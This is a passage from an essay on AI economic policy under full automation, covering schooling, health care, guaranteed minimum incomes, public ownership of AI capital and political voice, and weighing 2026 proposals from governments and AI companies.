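These grounds also all imply that a talent search can't replace schools and clinics for everyone. Children who failed even a perfect test of inventive promise could still suffer and make choices, and they would still live under laws that other people wrote. If protection rests on capability, rights or equal standing, these children would have a claim to good schooling even if it didn't make them happier. Supporters of the welfare view would usually favor good schooling too, because people who can read and vote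 are better able to protect themselves from neglect.

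## What AI policy would have to do on those grounds

A government that accepted any of these grounds would still have to decide what to teach, whom to treat first, how high to set a minimum income, who should own AI capital (the chips, data centres and models) and who should have a say. The instrumental case supported these five goods unevenly even when only people could invent, and full automation would remove most of that support.

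| Good | What the instrumental case used to justify | What is left after full automation | What the non-instrumental grounds require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Decent schools into the teens, then university for the ablest | Better-informed voters | Enough for everyone to run their own life and argue as an equal |
| Health care | Care for children and for adults who might invent | Control of infectious disease | Care according to need, at any age |
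| Income | Enough to keep children in school and buy new products | Almost nothing | A guaranteed minimum |
| Ownership of AI capital | Profits for successful inventors | Profits for whoever pays for the machines | A share of output that owners can't withdraw |
| Political voice | Freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs | Better public decisions | Equal votes that decide something |

### Schooling

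Schooling would change more than the other goods, because schools choose much of what they teach for its use at work. Someone who wants schools to produce inventors will favour maths and science, and will want to move the most promising pupils ahead. Once machines do all the research, the need for inventors no longer gives a fourteen-year-old a reason to learn algebra. She still has many reasons to learn on the non-instrumental grounds, though they won't always favour the same subjects.

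On the capability view, she should leave school able to read a contract, check a bill and follow what her doctor tells her. Music, sport and crafts would no longer be extras, because people without jobs need other things worth doing. On the equal standing view, she should also learn to make a case in public and answer someone who disagrees. Statistics would probably matter more than algebra. If her town votes on whether to pay for a treatment that "halves the risk" of a disease, she needs to see that this could mean a fall from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, which helps one person in a thousand.

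Capability doesn't require every child to master quadratic equations. Schools should still offer algebra, because children can't choose a subject they haven't encountered, and some of them will love it.

These grounds would also change who gets extra help. Suppose a school has ten spare hours of tutoring a week. Someone who cares only about progress would give them to the pupil most likely to invent something. Someone who thinks everybody should reach a threshold would give them to the ten-year-old who can't read, even if he learns slowly. A utilitarian might choose either pupil, depending on who would gain more from the lessons.

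The state should still require children to attend school when no job depends on it. This may seem harsh, but a boy who stops going at nine gives up choices that he doesn't yet understand. Adults can decide for themselves, so the state should offer them classes without making them attend. It could do so at any age, since nobody would need to finish their education before starting a career.

Schools would also lose some of the pressure to teach well. Employers notice when school-leavers can't write, and pupils work for exams partly because good marks lead to good jobs. Without jobs, a school could end up only minding children and few people would complain, so a government would have to check directly what children can do.

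*A matter of choice*, the United Nations Development Programme's 2025 Human Development Report, already recommends concentrating on what pupils learn, including critical and creative thinking, rather than simply adding years of school. It favours using AI to tailor lessons, but alongside teachers, because children also need social contact. Equal standing is another reason for that contact, since a child who learns everything at home from an AI tutor gets little practice in dealing with classmates who think she is wrong.

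### Health care

After full automation, the main selfish reason to pay for other people's health care is to avoid infection. A machine owner might pay to treat tuberculosis in a poor district because his own family could catch it, but he has no such reason to pay for arthritis treatment there.

All four grounds apply to both diseases. They could also change who gets treated first when treatment is scarce. In an epidemic, hospitals often vaccinate nurses early because other patients depend on them. If machines did the nursing, that reason would no longer apply, and doctors would have to decide by how badly off each patient is and how much the treatment would help.

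The right to "the highest attainable standard" of health requires more as new treatments are discovered. If an AI system finds a cure for a form of dementia, patients gain a claim to that cure. The formula can be reused without being used up, so treating one more patient costs only what it takes to make and deliver the drug, though a patent can keep the price higher. If AI cut the cost of finding and testing a drug from $2 billion to $200 million, the developer could recover that cost under a much shorter patent, and more people could afford the drug sooner.

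### Income and the cost of a guaranteed minimum

In the instrumental case, a secure income let families keep their children in school and gave people money to spend on new products, which encouraged firms to develop them. Machine owners need customers, but that doesn't give them a lasting reason to fund other people's spending. Suppose the state taxes an owner $100 and gives it to his neighbour, who spends it all in the owner's shop on goods that cost $60 to make. The owner has his $100 back but has given away $60 worth of goods. In a recession, payments like this can put idle factories back to work and leave everyone better off, but they don't help an owner whose machines could always be making something else he wants.

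An income guarantee would therefore have to rest on people's needs or rights, and its cost depends on how the state sets the minimum. If everyone gets the same payment, then

share of output = minimum ÷ output per person

Suppose output per person is $50,000 and the minimum is $10,000, or 20% of output. Suppose the economy then grows tenfold while prices and population stay the same.

| How the state sets the minimum | Minimum per person | Share of output |
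|---|---|---|
| Before growth | $10,000 | 20% |
| After growth: absolute standard, buying what it buys today | $10,000 | 2% |
| After growth: relative standard, a fifth of average income | $100,000 | 20% |
| After growth: mixed standard, four-fifths absolute and one-fifth relative | $28,000 | 5.6% |

The absolute standard fits Frankfurt's view that what matters is having enough. A person living on $10,000 would have only a fiftieth of the average income, but he would have no complaint if that was enough for him.

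Equal standing requires more, because what people need to take part in society depends on what others have. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. In an economy ten times as rich, the equivalent might be a good AI system. But nobody needs ten times as much food to be someone's equal. The mixed standard is therefore probably closest to Anderson's view, though its proportions are only a guess.

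The 2% could be too low even for an absolute standard. If half of the minimum goes on food and housing, and machines' demand for land and energy makes food and housing five times as expensive, the same standard of living will cost $30,000, or 6% of output.

A relative standard needs careful wording. Governments often measure poverty against the median income, which is the income of the person in the middle. Suppose a law sets the minimum at 60% of last year's median. Once more than half the population lives on the minimum, the minimum is also the median, so it falls by 40% every year. A minimum of $100,000 would fall below $8,000 within five years. Tying the minimum to average output avoids this.

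The money also has to reach people. India's digital identity and payment systems allow the government to send benefits directly to recipients. But failed identity checks have deprived some of the country's most vulnerable people of food rations and pensions, according to Weyl, Evans and White in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

### Ownership of AI capital

The instrumental case never required widespread ownership. If anything, it supported letting successful inventors keep large profits. Welfare doesn't require widespread ownership either, as long as people receive the minimum income. Equal standing comes closest to requiring it, because people are at the mercy of an owner or ruler who can stop their payments. A legal share in what the machines produce would make them more secure and, if it carried votes, could give them some control.

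Two American proposals from 2026 differ in size and in how much control they would give the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered 5% of the company's shares to a public wealth fund and proposed that other AI companies give similar stakes, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-off 50% tax on AI companies, paid in shares. In LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, the people who devised that tax write that it would make the public owners "with a voice" inside the companies.

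Either fund would pay each person very little at first. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, put OpenAI's value at $850 billion. Five per cent of that is $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each of some 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would get $5 a year. Sanders says his fund would be worth $7 trillion, or about $20,600 a person, which would pay about $820 a year at that rate. Its shares would have to become about twelve times as valuable to cover a $10,000 minimum. That could happen if AI made the economy ten times as large, but then the companies' owners would also have much more to lose by sharing.

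Both funds would belong to Americans. But welfare and human rights apply to people in every country, and if the $7 trillion were shared equally among everyone in the world, it would pay each person about $34 a year.

In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends giving people individual investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies. It wants to start before jobs disappear because the accounts take time to grow. At an optimistic 7% a year after inflation, $1,000 invested at birth becomes about $3,400 at eighteen. An account that paid out $10,000 a year at 4% would need $250,000 by then, so the state would have to put in about $74,000 at birth.

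People can also spend an account or sell what is in it. Anthropic would allow withdrawals for retraining and relocation. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many of them soon sold theirs cheaply. A common fund that nobody can sell avoids this problem, but it puts a government in charge of the money, and the oil states show that a government with its own income depends less on its citizens. One compromise would be to make the payments a legal right and let citizens elect the people who vote on the fund's behalf at company meetings.

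### Political voice

The Intelligence Curse points out that industrial states had to allow their scientists and entrepreneurs enough freedom to work. That gave rulers a practical reason to tolerate some free speech, though never much reason to give farm workers the vote. If machines do the research, rulers can have new medicines without having to tolerate outspoken scientists.

Equal standing is the strongest reason for everyone to have a say, because someone with half a vote is not an equal citizen. Someone with $28,000 where the average is $500,000 might still be one.

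For votes to decide anything, elected bodies would also need real power over the AI systems that run policing, payments and public information, and the law would have to limit how much of these systems any one owner could control. Governments would also need to tell people from machines, or one owner could flood a public consultation with a million invented citizens. Weyl and colleagues propose credentials that would let a person prove she is a unique human being without revealing who she is.

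They also describe Taiwan's use of Pol.is, a program that sorts people's opinions into clusters and finds statements that opposing groups support. This fits Anderson's idea of citizens who have to justify decisions to one another. But consultation is only advisory, so a government that didn't need its people could run excellent consultations and ignore the results.

### What current laws and proposals rest on

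The main new American state laws on AI protect people from disasters but don't address poverty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These protections don't depend on how useful a person is, since an AI-assisted attack could kill a retired bus driver as easily as an engineer. But a company could obey both laws while making half the country's workers unnecessary. SB 53 also begins planning for a public computing cluster, which might widen access to compute but wouldn't give anyone an income.

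The White House accord of September 2026 covers similar dangers with less force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: a company's controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers concerns schools, incomes or who owns AI.

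Documents that do discuss sharing the benefits of AI often start from usefulness. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Weyl and colleagues want people to flourish, but they defend spending on skills and institutions partly as necessary for the technology to succeed. That is a good argument as long as it is true, but it gives no reason to spend anything on people if the technology can succeed without them.

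UNDP gives both kinds of reason. Its goal is for people to be able to live lives they value and have reason to value. This is Sen's idea of capability, and it would still apply after full automation. But one of UNDP's three main recommendations is a "complementarity economy", in which AI adds to what workers can do. Here UNDP assumes that there will always be areas where people excel. In 2025 it wrote that AI "cannot frame problems", but AI agents have since chosen their own research questions. If machines could do everything, that recommendation would no longer help to reach UNDP's goal.

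Anthropic comes closer to planning for people whom nobody needs to employ. It groups its proposals by unemployment rate, at about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. At 10%, people who had used up their unemployment benefits would get help with food, housing and health care based on need. They would get more if they made themselves useful by taking work where staff were short, such as caring for the elderly. At the highest level, payments would move towards a common floor and stop following people's old wages. Anthropic lists a universal basic income and wealth funds as possibilities here, but isn't ready to recommend them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a basic income funded by taxing AI companies or capital gains could be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal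 Income* (2026).

Anthropic accepts that AI companies with transformative returns would have "an obligation to ensure those returns are broadly shared", but doesn't explain where the obligation comes from. That source affects who gets what, because payment for training text would leave out people who never wrote any, while payment based on need would include them. The framework also offers little on children's education or political voice, and mentions schools mainly as places that need staff.

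OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents ideas that the company calls "early and exploratory". They include a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital gains and trials of a four-day week at full pay, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI compares access to AI to literacy or electricity, because people need it to take part in the economy. This argument depends on people being useful to the economy, so it would weaken if the economy stopped needing them. The wealth fund doesn't have this problem, since it could pay citizens whether or not they produced anything.

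The companies' motives may differ from their stated reasons. According to the Financial Times report, OpenAI offered shares to secure good relations with the administration and reduce political trouble. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A wealth fund could still be a good idea. But a company that gives away shares to win goodwill has less reason to be generous once it no longer needs it, so the public would need to own the shares outright before then.

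### Whether moral arguments can carry political weight

Advocates often appeal to self-interest because they expect it to persuade people who don't care about fairness. Large companies do the same when they explain why they want a diverse staff. London Business School's *The business case for diversity is backfiring* reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies make the "business case", that diversity improves performance. Far fewer make the "fairness case", that diversity is the right thing to do.

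*The Business Case for Diversity Backfires* (Georgeac and Rattan, 2022) tested how the two arguments affect the people they are about. In one experiment, 151 LGBTQ+ professionals read either a business case or a fairness case from an organisation they might join. Those who read the business case expected to feel less at home there, and so found the organisation less attractive. An experiment with 371 job seekers in science and engineering found the same for women but not for men. Among 480 Black students, the business case did worse than both the fairness case and a comparison text.

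Georgeac and Rattan's explanation is that the business case makes people worry that an employer will judge them as members of a group. The fairness case caused about half as much of this worry, according to Carrier Management, a magazine for insurance executives. Rattan thinks giving no justification may work best.

If people react to governments in the same way, poor families could feel less like equal citizens when told that the state pays for their schools because one of their children might invent something. On Anderson's view, that would be a harm in itself. But the reaction might be weaker because the instrumental case covers everybody's children instead of singling out a group. The experiments also measured how people felt about joining an organisation, not whether taxpayers would support a policy, so the argument might still persuade taxpayers even if it puts off the families it is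 meant to help.

History is a better guide to those who pay. In 1833 the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire and to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. Campaigners had relied heavily on moral arguments, and enslaved people had no votes. But a large revolt in Jamaica had recently shown how dangerous it could be to keep slavery. Moral argument seems to have counted for a good deal, but fear and the generous payment to those who stood to lose also helped.

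### Securing entitlements early

The main argument for acting early is that people still have votes and labour to bargain with. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that even great wealth from AI would not remove the need to worry, because neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point. They think people should distrust any comfortable arrangement in which they have no power. They would therefore rather develop technology that keeps people economically useful than rely on payments. That could prolong the selfish motive to invest in people, but it would do nothing for someone too ill to work.

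Legal entitlements would cover her, but some are much easier to undo than others. Ephram Nestor had paid into Social Security, the American state pension, for nearly two decades. In 1956 the government deported him for having once been a Communist and stopped paying his pension. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that his contributions gave him no property right to it. Illinois, by contrast, protects public employees' pensions in its constitution. In 2015 its highest court struck down a law that cut them, although the state was badly short of money. A constitutional right is safer because a legislature can't repeal it with an ordinary vote, but it still depends on the government obeying the courts.

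Agreement may also be easier to win early. Few voters in 2026 can be sure that their children will own much AI capital, so most have a selfish reason to want a guarantee. Legislators could write the law to take effect only if machines displaced many workers, so it would cost little until then. Anthropic proposes automatic triggers of this kind for longer unemployment benefits. The official unemployment rate would be a poor trigger for a permanent guarantee, however, because it counts only people who are looking for work and could fall if half the population gave up looking. Anthropic also recommends watching labour's share of national income, which would be harder to misread.

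Political voice and schooling are the most urgent. People who lose their political voice will find it hard to defend anything else. A child who starts school in 2026 will first vote in about 2039, so if schools stop teaching children to weigh an argument, the effect won't appear in elections for more than a decade.

An early law can also lock in the wrong policy. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could strengthen the link between jobs and income when people need it to weaken. A constitutional guarantee of $10,000 a year for everyone might seem generous in 2026 but miserly after the economy had grown tenfold. It would be safer to guarantee a share of average output and let later legislatures raise the share.

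Acting early offers much less to people who never had any bargaining power over the companies or governments concerned. Only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to International Labour Organization figures that Anthropic cites. A farm worker in Malawi can't vote in American elections or go on strike against a Californian AI company, but her claim on grounds of welfare or human rights is as good as any Californian's. A treaty could commit the countries where AI companies are based to share some of their tax revenue, but voters in those countries would have little selfish reason to support it.
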